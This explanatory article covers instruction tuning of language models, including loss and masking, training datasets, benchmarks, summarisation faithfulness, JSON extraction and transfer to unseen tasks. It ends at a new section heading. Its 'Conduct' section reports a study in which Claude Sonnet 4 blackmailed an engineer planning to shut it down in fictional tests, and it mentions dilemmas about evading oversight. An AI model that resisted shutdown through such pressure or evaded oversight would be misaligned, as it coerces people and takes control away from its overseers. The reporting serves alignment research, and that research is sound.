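# What instruction tuning teaches a language model beyond following formats

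## What is instruction tuning, and what does the training ask of the model?

Instruction tuning is a stage in training large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers take a model that has only learned to continue text and train it on many instructions paired with good responses, so that it becomes likely to produce responses of that kind. The technique took shape in 2021 and 2022 and is now a standard step in building an assistant. Researchers agree that it turns a text predictor into a model that answers requests, but they disagree about how much else it teaches.

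A *base model* has only been through *pretraining*, in which the developer trains it on a vast body of web pages, books, papers and code to give a high probability to each next token (a word or a piece of one). Given the request "Summarise this article in two sentences" and a news article about a town closing its bridge for repairs, it produces whatever would plausibly follow in a document that begins this way. That might be a summary or the article's next paragraph. It might also be "Now give three reasons why the repairs were late", since requests to summarise an article often appear at the top of school worksheets. An instruction-tuned model writes a two-sentence summary and stops. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a shorter example, in which a model should not follow "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" with "Give me a recipe for cake".

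On this account, a base model's output is not an attempt at a right answer. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, give the example of textbooks, which print wrong answers on purpose to explain the mistake. They found such passages in a pretraining corpus for OLMo, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, including one that explains a common error about supply and demand. A base model that completes an exam question with the wrong option, and then explains why that option is wrong, has done what its training rewarded.

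### The chat template and the loss

To turn such a model into an assistant, developers need to show where the request ends and the answer begins, and they do this with a *chat template*. The template puts one marker before the instruction to open the user's turn, another before the response to open the assistant's turn, and an end marker after the response, so that the pair becomes one string. The labels inside the markers matter little. Hewitt and colleagues replaced the words for user and assistant with meaningless letters and reached the same conclusions. The consistent pattern matters more, because in the training data a response to the instruction always follows the second marker.

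The training then looks much like pretraining. At each position in the response, the model gives some probability to the token that the example has there, and the *loss* is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. For a response of n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × the sum, over j from 1 to n, of log p(token j | instruction, tokens 1 to j−1)

A token's loss is 0 if the model gave it probability 1, 0.69 if it gave it 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave it 0.01. Each training step shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Hewitt and colleagues average −log p(response | instruction) over instruction-response pairs, while Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, divide the summed loss by the total number of response tokens. Over a whole dataset, the two averages differ only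 by a constant factor.

Suppose the instruction is "Which city is the capital of Australia?" and the target response has four tokens: "It", "is", "Canberra" and the end marker. The probabilities in this example are invented, and a real training step would change them far less.

| Response token | Probability before | Cost before | Probability after | Cost after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.20 | 1.61 |
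| is | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Canberra | 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| end marker | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.15 | 1.90 |
| Average | | 2.16 | | 1.23 |

The probability of the whole response rises about fortyfold, from 0.00018 to 0.00735. More than nine tenths of the improvement comes from the first word and the end marker, which start the answer and stop it. The name of the city contributes very little because this imaginary model already gave it a reasonable probability. The example shows only that the gains from real tuning could be divided this way, and whether they are is an empirical question.

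If the target is "Sydney" instead, the formula stays the same, even though the answer is now false and the model gave Canberra a higher probability. If the model gave Sydney a probability of 0.05, the loss on that token is 3.00, compared with 1.20 for Canberra. Training therefore pushes the model harder towards the wrong city than it did towards the right one, because the push is stronger the further the example is from what the model would have written.

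The loss also doesn't check whether a response meets the instruction's requirements. If the instruction had added "in one word", the three-word target would break it, and the loss would still train the model to copy that target. A forbidden word that takes up one token of a 200-token response gets the same weight in the average as any other token. The loss also covers only the response in the training example, so training on a single exchange doesn't measure whether the model would still respect a request by the tenth turn. Including conversations in the data only partly solves this. *K2-V2* (2025), the paper on the open model of the same name, describes splitting each conversation into one training sample per turn, with the earlier turns as context, so the model always reads the dataset's earlier answers instead of its own.

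The sum leaves out the instruction's tokens, which the model reads but isn't trained to predict. Practitioners call this *masking*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason: an assistant should learn to write answers, and training it to predict the user's question wastes effort and may lead it to memorise prompts.

That reasoning is sensible, but the evidence that masking is the best choice is weak. In *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta, with the instruction tokens included in the loss. On a dataset of 13,533 long instructions with brief answers, this raised its win rate on a chat benchmark from 4.4% to 9.8%. On LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen pairs, the win rate stayed at 33%. They attribute the gains to less overfitting, since a model that learns only from a few short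 answers soon memorises them. Chatterjee and colleagues gave instructions and responses separate weights between 0 and 1, training 525 models from five base models and three datasets. In none of the 15 combinations did the standard setting (0 for the instruction, 1 for the response) come out best on average. The best setting beat it by a mean of 6.55%, with individual gains from 0.45% to 20%. These gains are somewhat overstated, because the team picked the best of 35 settings using the same benchmarks on which it reported the results. Still, masking looks more like a convention than a choice based on experimental evidence. In many of Chatterjee and colleagues' cases, training on the instructions alone improved instruction following over the base model, and Hewitt and colleagues got much of the usual effect from *response tuning*, which drops the instructions and keeps the responses.

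### The training pairs and where they come from

Two invented pairs show what the data look like. The second asks for JSON, a text format that programs can read.

| Task | Instruction and input | Target response |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Summarise this article in two sentences. *The council voted on Monday to close the 1931 bridge from May to September, after inspectors found rust in two of its supports. A free ferry will run every twenty minutes. Shopkeepers on the east bank fear for their summer trade.* | The town will close its 1931 bridge from May to September to repair two rusted supports. A free ferry will run in the meantime, but shopkeepers expect to lose trade. |
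| JSON extraction | Give the name, date and number of guests as JSON. *Hello, Dana Okafor here. Could you keep a table for six on 14 March?* | `{"name": "Dana Okafor", "date": "14 March", "guests": 6}` |

In 2021 and 2022, several groups built the first large collections of such pairs from existing language-processing datasets, such as sets for translation or question answering, using templates to rewrite each item as an instruction with a response. FLAN, T0 and Natural Instructions were all made this way. Natural Instructions covers 61 tasks with 193,000 examples, by Shi and colleagues' count. The groups wanted to know whether a model trained on some tasks could do others. For InstructGPT (2022), OpenAI instead had people write the responses, to requests closer to what users bring. According to Hewitt and colleagues, the release of ChatGPT late that year moved the field's attention towards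 such everyday goals.

According to *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026), researchers turned to models for their data because human writing is expensive. Self-Instruct (2022) had a language model generate both new instructions and the responses to them. Stanford's Alpaca (2023) used this method with OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to generate 52,002 pairs, and a Llama model trained on them followed instructions well enough to surprise people at the time. A few months later, LIMA used only about a thousand chosen pairs to support the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, the claim that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining.

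Developers of open models have since moved to larger datasets. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports 939,104 prompts in OLMo 2's mixture, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) lists 2,152,112 for its successor. These include 310,572 reasoning problems with checkable answers, 302,406 prompts from WildChat (a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT), 227,579 examples of tool use, and 136,833 instructions with precise requirements on the output. FLAN still makes up about 4% of the total. K2-V2's mixture has about 10 million documents. A model tuned on data like these also practises mathematics, programming and tool use, so "learning to follow instructions" describes only part of its training.

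Task labels can also mislead about what a model has practised. In *Tucano 2 Cool*, Corrêa, Sen and colleagues (2026) assembled 4.1 million pairs for Portuguese models. The pairs covered twelve task types and included 128,669 summaries and 163,542 examples of structured output. For the final mixture, they kept only pairs with a high quality score, except in the general category. Structured output then made up 4% of the tokens and summaries 0.03%.

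In Tucano's data, a model wrote every response, and a second model, trained on a third model's ratings, was used to filter them, with a threshold of 3.5 out of 5 in the first round. Datasets of this kind contain mostly good answers, but also some bad ones that the filter scored highly, and the same loss applies to both. Chan and colleagues argue that it is fair to judge a tuned model by correctness because the text after the assistant's marker always demonstrates success, but that isn't always true in these datasets.

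### The stages that follow

Instruction tuning is usually the first stage of *post-training*, which is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. OLMo 2 went through two further stages that have become common. In *preference tuning*, the model is given an instruction with a better and a worse response, and learns to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a widely used method for this. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), the model writes its own answers, and a program rewards those that pass a test, such as giving the right result to a sum. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports that, for the smallest OLMo 2 model, supervised tuning uses the loss described above on assistant tokens only, and the reward in RLVR is ten times the checking program's score.

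Preference tuning and RLVR supply some of what the supervised loss lacks. Preference tuning includes bad answers that are labelled as bad. RLVR trains on answers the model itself wrote, and can withhold the reward when an answer misses the word limit by one word.

### Two yardsticks

Studies of instruction tuning rely heavily on two benchmarks. *AlpacaEval* measures how well a model answers open-ended requests. The model under test and a reference model respond to the same 805 prompts, and a third model, the judge, picks the better response to each. The score is the share of comparisons that the tested model wins. The first version uses text-davinci-003 as the reference and GPT-4 as the judge. The second uses GPT-4 as the reference and GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Many papers report a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the judges' bias toward long answers.

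A win rate is hard to interpret without knowing the reference it was measured against. Shi and colleagues report that Llama-2-Chat, Meta's tuned assistant, scores 79% on the first version and 6.5% on the second. Researchers can also choose a reference to suit their question. Hewitt and colleagues compare each altered model with an ordinarily tuned copy of the same base model, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality.

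*IFEval* checks responses with a program instead of a judge. Its prompts include requirements of 25 kinds, such as a minimum number of words, a required keyword, a ban on commas or an answer entirely in JSON. The score is the share of requirements, or of whole prompts, that the responses satisfy. This makes the score objective but narrow, since a dull or false response can still meet every requirement.

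A model can improve on IFEval without improving on AlpacaEval, and vice versa. While preparing Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tuned OLMo 2 on a base mixture of 100,000 examples and on versions of that mixture with one type of data added. Extra data with precise instructions raised IFEval from 61.7 to 74.1 but barely changed AlpacaEval, which went from 5.8 to 5.5. Extra WildChat conversations raised AlpacaEval from 5.8 to 19.2 but lowered IFEval slightly, to 59.7. A claim that a model "follows instructions better" should therefore name the benchmark.

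### What a base model and an instruct model differ in

Much of the evidence compares a base model with the assistant that its developer released, the *instruct model*. It is tempting to credit the whole difference to instruction tuning. But an instruct model is not an *SFT-only checkpoint*, a saved copy of the model from just after supervised fine-tuning and before anything else. Ettinger and colleagues publish scores for each stage of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, which show how much can hang on this:

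| Benchmark | After supervised tuning | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 65.1 | 79.6 | 87.3 |
| AIME 2024 (harder problems) | 6.7 | 23.5 | 44.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| IFEval | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |

The training stages after supervised tuning add little to the model's score on IFEval, but they double its score on AlpacaEval and raise its score on the AIME problems more than sixfold. Someone who studied only the released model would attribute all of these gains to "tuning".

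Even the first column doesn't isolate the effect of the supervised stage, because the team began that stage from a version of Olmo 3 that it had already tuned on long written-out reasoning. It did so because this gave better results. In a trial with an intermediate model, scores were 3.3 points higher on average and 3.7 points higher on IFEval.

Few open model families include both a base model and a version that had only supervised tuning. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) surveyed the common families for such pairs and accepted two, OLMo 2 and Mistral-7B. However, it wrongly lists OLMo-2-Instruct as purely supervised. The OLMo 2 report describes DPO and RLVR after the supervised stage. The developers also released a separate SFT checkpoint, which is the right one to compare with the base model. *Represented but misread* (2026) uses that checkpoint, along with the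 checkpoints for each stage of OLMo 3 7B and of Apertus 1.5 8B, another fully open model. With checkpoints from each stage, researchers can tell which stage produced a change.

The chat template also complicates comparisons between base and instruct models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small base model from Alibaba, produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts. The study therefore used plain text for the base model and the template for the instruct model, and notes that this comparison mixes the effects of post-training and prompt format.

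Recent base models complicate the comparison too, because they have often seen instructions already. Some of this text occurs naturally on the web. *BeyondWeb* (2025) had GPT-4 classify 10,000 samples from C4, a large web corpus, and about 2.7% counted as conversational. Some is chatbot output that has leaked onto the web. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral were trained on other models' output. Developers also add a good deal of it deliberately. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists instruction-response prompts among the usual ingredients of *mid-training*, the last part of pretraining, when developers switch to smaller and better data. The developers of the models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) added instruction-like text at this stage to familiarize the models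 with the format of their evaluation tasks.

Olmo 3's mid-training mixture of 100 billion tokens contains 5 billion from FLAN and 1.1 billion from an earlier instruction-tuning set. Together these make up about 16 million documents, more than seven times the number of prompts in the instruction tuning that follows. The team removed the chat markers from this text because, in trials that kept them, the base model produced the markers in its answers, which broke the scoring and lowered its result on a set of school maths problems from 49 to 0. The Olmo 3 base model therefore first sees the markers in supervised tuning, after it has already trained on millions of requests and answers. *FineInstructions* (2026) generates instruction-answer pairs from web documents and pretrains a model from scratch on nothing else.

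This matters for any experiment in which a little tuning appears to do a lot, since the base model may have learned most of the behavior in pretraining. To guard against this, Hewitt and colleagues ran their experiments on both Llama-2-7B, whose pretraining data Meta has not disclosed, and a February 2024 OLMo model, whose developers deliberately kept instruction data out of pretraining. They reached similar conclusions with both models.

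## What changes after tuning on tasks such as summarisation and structured output, and does it carry over to other tasks?

When asked for a summary, a language model may continue the article instead, or keep writing past the point where the summary should end. Instruction tuning corrects both problems very well. There is weaker evidence that it reduces errors about the source in fluent summaries, and some evidence suggests it makes such errors more common.

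### Summaries

Most collections of instruction data include summarisation, as *The Current State of Summarization* (2023) notes, so nearly every tuned model has practised it. The best-known evidence that this practice matters is now historical. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, had people rate summaries by ten models of the time. These are some of the ratings for 100 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail:

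| Model | Prompt | Faithful to the article | Coherence (1 to 5) | Relevance (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Instruction only | 76% | 2.65 | 3.50 |
| Tuned GPT-3, 350 million | Instruction only | 88% | 4.02 | 4.26 |
| Tuned GPT-3, 175 billion | Instruction only | 99% | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion | Instruction and five examples | 99% | 3.95 | 4.34 |

The small tuned model has a five-hundredth of the parameters of the untuned GPT-3 but beat it on all three ratings, so the team credited instruction tuning rather than size. With five example summaries in its prompt (last row), the untuned model also reached 99% on faithfulness and came close to the tuned one on coherence and relevance, without any change to its parameters. This suggests that it could already write faithful summaries and mainly lacked a clear sign that one should come next. In one case,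 GPT-3 summarised an article about a £140,000 handbag in a paragraph and then added "What is the main idea of the article?", as a reading exercise might. The paragraph also called the bag the most expensive in the world, which the article contradicts.

The study can't show how much of this came from supervised tuning. Zhang and colleagues count reinforcement learning from human feedback as instruction tuning too, and they had to infer the details of OpenAI's training from the names of the models.

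Models pick up the standard of accuracy in their examples along with the length and style, as results on the second dataset, XSUM, show. XSUM uses the opening sentence of a BBC article as its summary, and the raters judged only 37% of these reference summaries faithful to the rest of the article. Summaries from Pegasus and BRIO, two older models fine-tuned on such references, were faithful 57% and 58% of the time. Even the large tuned GPT-3 fell from 97% to 77% when its prompt contained five of the references.

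More recent work on small models attributes much less improvement to tuning. In *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models, including five pairs of a base model and its released instruct version, on two-sentence summaries of 2,000 news articles. They measured quality by similarity to summaries from two large chat models, and used an automatic detector to find the share of summaries consistent with the article.

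| Model | Similarity, base | Similarity, instruct | Consistent, base | Consistent, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 0.5B | 68.9 | 68.4 | 94.5% | 89.0% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 71.4 | 71.4 | 96.5% | 92.5% |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 67.8 | 67.9 | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 60.2 | 72.2 | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.3 | 74.4 | 95.2% | 94.7% |

Only the Llama models wrote clearly better summaries after tuning. Their base versions included too many details, and the instruct versions wrote more general summaries. The other models improved little, partly because the software cut off each output at the first line break and the team removed incomplete sentences, so the base models didn't need to stop on their own. The Qwen2 and InternLM2 base models may also have seen many instructions in pretraining.

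The fall in consistency in all five pairs is harder to interpret. The detector tends to score copied text highly. Pegasus, which often copies whole sentences from the article, scored 99.9%. If the instruct models reword more, they are more likely to make errors, and a drop of a few points might result from writing more useful summaries. These models are also released assistants, so a later stage of training could have caused the drop. Still, the table rules out the general claim that tuning makes small models more faithful.

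Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, separated the stages of training. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the conclusion of a large study. The documents in a pair are identical except that the model agrees with the claim in one, and the other makes the opposite claim. A faithful summary reports the claim either way, and may add a separate disclaimer. The measure is the share of summaries that are faithful when the model agrees with the claim, minus the share when it disagrees.

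After supervised tuning alone, this gap was small, at 4.2 percentage points for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 (another open model from the Allen Institute), 6.3 for the 8-billion version and 5.0 for the 7-billion Olmo 3. DPO raised it to 31.2, 26.1 and 11.3 points. On topics such as health misinformation and social bias, the larger Tulu model's summaries were 90.9% faithful before DPO and 36.3% after it. The errors also became harder to spot, as the share of summaries that reported the opposite of the source without any warning rose from 6.2% to 46.9%.

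DPO accounts for only part of the gap. When Zahraei and colleagues ran both stages themselves on Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 9.7 points after supervised tuning and 21.8 after DPO, so nearly half was there before DPO. Removing the safety examples from the training data reduced these figures only to 8.7 and 20.2. Some of the gap may predate tuning, since a base model also has beliefs that can override a source. For the base model of Olmo 3, the team used a different measure, comparing the probabilities that each checkpoint gives to faithful and unfaithful summaries. The base model favoured faithful summaries more strongly than the finished assistant did on the safety topics, but the reverse was true on other topics.

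Training can target faithfulness directly. Zahraei and colleagues cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points by rebuilding the DPO pairs so that the faithful summary of a disagreeable source was always preferred. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, used summaries with the unfaithful words and phrases labelled. All three methods they tried for learning from the labels made summaries more faithful. Unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of the labelled words, worked best.

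### Structured output

Programs that use a model's output often need it as JSON that matches a *schema*, a description of the fields the output must have and the type of value in each. An output can fail because it isn't valid JSON, because it is valid JSON but doesn't fit the schema, or because it fits the schema but contains the wrong values.

In *SLOT*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) give a real case of the third kind. The text is "Near The Rice Boat you can visit coffee shop called Giraffe." Suppose the schema requires three text fields, for the name, the type of place and what it is near. They observed the third output below, and the first two are invented for comparison.

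| Output | Valid JSON | Fits the schema | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"name": "Giraffe", "eatType": "coffee shop"` | No | No | No |
| `{"name": "Giraffe", "eatType": "coffee shop"}` | Yes | No | No |
| `{"name": "The Rice Boat", "eatType": "coffee shop", "near": "Giraffe"}` | Yes | Yes | No |
| `{"name": "Giraffe", "eatType": "coffee shop", "near": "The Rice Boat"}` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A program can catch the first two errors. It would accept the third and send the customer to the wrong place.

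Released assistants now rarely fail at the first two levels and often fail at the third. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting facts from encyclopedia passages, scanned documents and meeting transcripts, all supplied as text. The top model overall, GPT-5.4, fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, but got 79.8% of individual values and 46.9% of full responses right. The true error rate is lower because the scoring is strict. For example, it counts "United States" as wrong where the answer key has "American". But *ExtractBench* (2026), which uses long PDF documents and schemas with up to hundreds of fields, found the same pattern. In one of its five domains, 90% of outputs were valid but 12.5% passed.

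Developers can make outputs fit a schema without any training by using *constrained decoding*, in which software blocks every next token that would break the schema. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) tested this on small models and found that outputs that would have been invalid became valid but wrong. *SO-Bench* (2025), which asks models to extract data from images, found a milder version of this effect with GPT-4o. OpenAI's structured-output mode raised the share of outputs that fit the schema from 92.4% to 99.7%, while the share of correct fields fell from 63.0% to 60.5%.

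A model trained on some schemas may have learned to read schemas in general or only the particular fields it saw. Wang and colleagues tested this by tuning Mistral-7B to turn text into JSON. They trained one version on about 51,000 examples from three public datasets, including E2E, which consists of restaurant descriptions like the one above. They trained another on 126,000 synthetic examples with schemas from many industries, and a third on both sets. The table shows how often the output fitted the schema and, after the slash, how similar its values were to the correct ones.

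| Training data | E2E (restaurants) | ToTTo (table descriptions) | GitHub issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three public datasets | 100 / 97.8 | 11.8 / 37.3 | 20.7 / 25.5 |
| Varied synthetic data | 99.96 / 85.4 | 98.8 / 96.5 | 88.1 / 81.7 |
| Both | 100 / 98.7 | 98.3 / 96.7 | 93.1 / 85.9 |

None of the versions trained on ToTTo or the GitHub issues. The first version was perfect on restaurants but nearly useless on new kinds of schema, as one would expect if it had learned the recurring fields of three datasets. The second had never trained on the restaurant dataset and still fitted its schemas almost every time, but its values were clearly less accurate than those of the version that had trained on it. The ability to follow a schema therefore carried over better than the ability to fill in the right values. Some of that difference may come from the dataset's conventions, which a model can learn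 only from the dataset.

The synthetic set was also more than twice as large, so size could explain part of its advantage. *SO-Bench* removed this difference by tuning three versions of a 3-billion-parameter vision-language model on 35,000 examples each, with synthetic schemas, real-world schemas or a mixture. The version tuned only on synthetic schemas did much worse on real ones. Synthetic data, even when varied, may therefore not cover the range of what users ask for.

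In *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a much broader set of real schemas, gathering about 40,000 from public sources. They trained on 36,960 and tested on the other 3,746. Supervised tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct outputs on these unseen schemas from 36.5% to 60.6%. The largest gain was in handling special characters such as backslashes, from 12.0% to 60.6%. Success on complex schemas rose from 64.3% to 74.6%.

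The same training made the model worse at giving correct answers within a schema. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, its score for correct answers in the required structure fell from 95.9% to 89.5%. On MATH-500, a harder set, it fell from 85.6% to 63.8%. When the team left out the chat and tool-use examples it had mixed into the training, the scores were lower still, at 78.4% and 46.0%. One explanation is that the main training task accepted any content that fitted the schema, so the model practised filling fields without having to make the content correct.

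That can't be the whole explanation, because reinforcement learning on the same schemas did far less damage. The model trained this way reached 79.7% success on unseen schemas and scored 90.9% on GSM8K and 88.0% on MATH-500. Training a model on its own outputs probably disturbs its other abilities less than training it to copy outputs from elsewhere.

### Tasks the model never trained on

A model that follows a new output schema is still doing the same kind of task it was tuned on. The groups that built the first instruction collections hoped that tuning would also let models do other kinds of tasks from instructions alone.

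*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021) tested whether instruction tuning carries over to new types of task. The researchers sorted 62 datasets into 12 groups by type of task and held out one whole group at a time. To test natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), they tuned a model on other groups and gave it no inference data. Their 137-billion-parameter model, FLAN, beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither had examples in the prompt. Training on more groups improved results on the held-out ones.

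Tuning helped little, however, on tasks that already amount to continuing a text, such as choosing the most likely ending of a story. It also lowered scores on unseen tasks in models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The team suggested that learning the training tasks had used up these smaller models' capacity.

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) showed that a model does not have to be very large to generalise to new types of task. Its model, T0, has 11 billion parameters and a different architecture from FLAN's. The team left four types of task out of training, including inference and working out which word a pronoun refers to. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, a model 16 times its size, on 9 of 11 datasets for those tasks. Its training did include well-known summarisation datasets in instruction form, according to *The Current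 State of Summarization*.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) has 1,616 tasks, each with a written definition and examples. An 11-billion-parameter model trained on part of the collection scored 62.0 on 119 English tasks of unseen types, compared with 52.1 for the much larger InstructGPT. The score measures word overlap with the correct answer. The smaller model had an advantage because it had been trained on definitions and answers in the collection's style.

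In the study, scores on unseen tasks kept rising as the number of training tasks grew, but using more than about 64 examples per task barely improved them. A model with 770 million parameters trained on 757 tasks did about as well as one with 3 billion parameters trained on 128 tasks.

Real tasks differ in difficulty and overlap in content, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of variety. Zhang, Wang and Charton avoided this problem in *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (2024) by using an artificial task in which each instruction is a rule for rewriting a string. Given "replace ab with c" and the string "xxabx", the model should return "xxcx", or the original string if it doesn't contain "ab". The researchers trained small models on a fixed total number of examples and varied how many rules these covered. Models trained on fewer than about 300 rules failed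 on new ones, however many examples of each rule they saw, while those trained on 1,000 or more succeeded even with few examples of each.

This sharp threshold looks like a switch from memorising rules to learning how to apply one, and it matches the pattern in the JSON experiments. The exact number won't transfer to natural language, where instructions differ in far more ways. *Only-IF* (2024), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that variety within a few kinds of rule was not enough, and that models did better when the same amount of data covered more kinds. These results concern doing an unfamiliar task correctly. A model needs far less variety to learn to answer requests at all, and can learn this even from tuning on poems alone.

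### Whether the instructions matter

Success on unseen tasks doesn't prove that a model used the instructions. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) tuned T5 models on altered versions of Super-NaturalInstructions. One version reduced each task definition to the form of the answer, such as the list of permitted labels. Another paired example inputs with wrong outputs. Models tuned on either version did nearly as well as models tuned on the original instructions and examples.

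For example, suppose the full definition of a task is "Read the review and decide whether the customer is satisfied. Answer yes or no," and the stripped version is "Answer yes or no." An untuned model may reply to the full version with another review, which scores zero. A model that has learned only to pick one of the permitted words will be right about half the time.

Kung and Peng compared instruction tuning with random guessing on unseen classification tasks. Untuned T5 gave exactly the right answer 30% of the time, and T5 tuned on limited data did so 43% of the time. Choosing at random from the permitted labels scored 42.6%. Nearly all of the apparent gain from tuning could therefore have come from learning what an answer looks like.

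This is a serious objection to the early results, many of which rely on tasks with only a few possible answers. It is weaker against FLAN's largest model. When Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from its training data, its average score on unseen groups of tasks fell from 55.2 to 37.3. Replacing the instructions with only the dataset's name gave about 47. These versions also removed the permitted labels, so the comparison with Kung and Peng isn't exact, but the model clearly benefited from something in the written instructions.

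The objection also applies only weakly to open-ended requests. "Write an apology to a customer whose parcel arrived wet" has no list of permitted answers to guess from, and knowing only that the response should be a short letter leaves out almost everything that would make it good. The finding that a small T5 model ignores the definition of a classification task is therefore little evidence about whether a current assistant reads a request like this one. But it is a good reason to distrust any claim of transfer that rests on multiple-choice scores without a guessing baseline.

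### Conduct

Developers also use supervised tuning to shape how a model behaves when it could do harm. Nobody can list every such situation in advance, so this training also has to carry over to new cases, and the stakes are higher than in tasks such as summarisation.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic using fictional dilemmas in which the model has a goal and finds an unethical way to pursue it, such as blackmailing an engineer who plans to shut it down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of these tests on average. The team first trained it on about 10,000 very similar situations in which the assistant always resisted the temptation, but the rate fell only to 15%.

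The team then generated new responses to similar situations, using an extra instruction that encouraged the model to think about its values, and removed that instruction before training. The new responses showed the same good conduct but more often included an explanation for it, and the rate fell to about 3%. With nearly three times as much data, it fell to about 1%. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the situations stayed much the same and mainly the responses changed.

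Training on either version of the near-copies brought no improvement on separate automated audits, which look for misconduct in a wider range of situations. The benefits did carry over from a dataset in which the AI faces no temptation. In it, a *user* describes a dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the assistant gives careful advice. With 3 million tokens of this, the model did as well on the original dilemmas as with 85 million tokens of near-copies, and it also had the best overall score on the audits.

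Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the principles behind good conduct is more effective than showing the conduct alone. Their data support this, but don't settle what the model learned from the advice. Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how it should act and why. When the team skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, so the subject matter was not enough by itself. But the rewriting may have improved the advice as well as the reasons for it. The conversations also covered a wider range of situations than the near-copies did. Variety alone helps with strings and schemas, so it may have helped here too.

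Claude Sonnet 4 was already a finished assistant with a settled character, so a base model might learn something different from the same conversations.

Anthropic used the narrower method on a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by including the near-copies in its training. The model then almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from that training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on the near-copies.

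## How little training is enough to make a model follow instructions?

A model needs very little training to start answering requests. Since 2023, researchers have removed most of the training examples, then the training itself, then the instructions, and finally any resemblance between the training examples and the test requests. The models kept answering after nearly all of these changes, though less well.

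### A thousand chosen pairs

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, an early base model from Meta, on 1,000 pairs of requests and responses. Other instruction collections at the time ran to millions. The team took 400 pairs from the question-and-answer forums of Stack Exchange, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, 150 from a creative writing forum on Reddit and 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions, and wrote the other 200 themselves. They wanted varied requests but a uniform style of response. From Stack Exchange, they kept only answers that scored at least 10, were 1,200 to 4,096 characters long and weren't written in the first person.

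Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 new requests with those of other models from April 2023. They rated LIMA's response at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. They preferred GPT-4's response in the other 57% of its comparisons with LIMA. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on Alpaca's 52,000 pairs.

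Of 50 responses checked directly, 44 met the requirements of the request. For 43 of those requests, the training data contained an example of a similar form, such as another letter or request for advice. In a set of 20 requests with no such example, four responses failed. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the model could handle only the forms it had seen.

Further trials with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA suggest why so few pairs were enough. ChatGPT graded the responses on a scale of 1 to 6. Training on up to 16 times as many Stack Exchange pairs did not improve the grade, but filtering the pairs for quality and style raised it by half a point. Stack Exchange's varied questions also worked better than the same number of wikiHow's "how to" questions, although the sites differ in other ways too.

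As training went on, LIMA got worse at predicting Stack Exchange answers it hadn't seen, while the quality of its own answers rose. The improvement therefore didn't come from more accurate prediction of text like the training examples. Because the loss was a poor guide to progress, the team had to choose the final version by looking at its responses to 50 other requests.

### Three examples and no training

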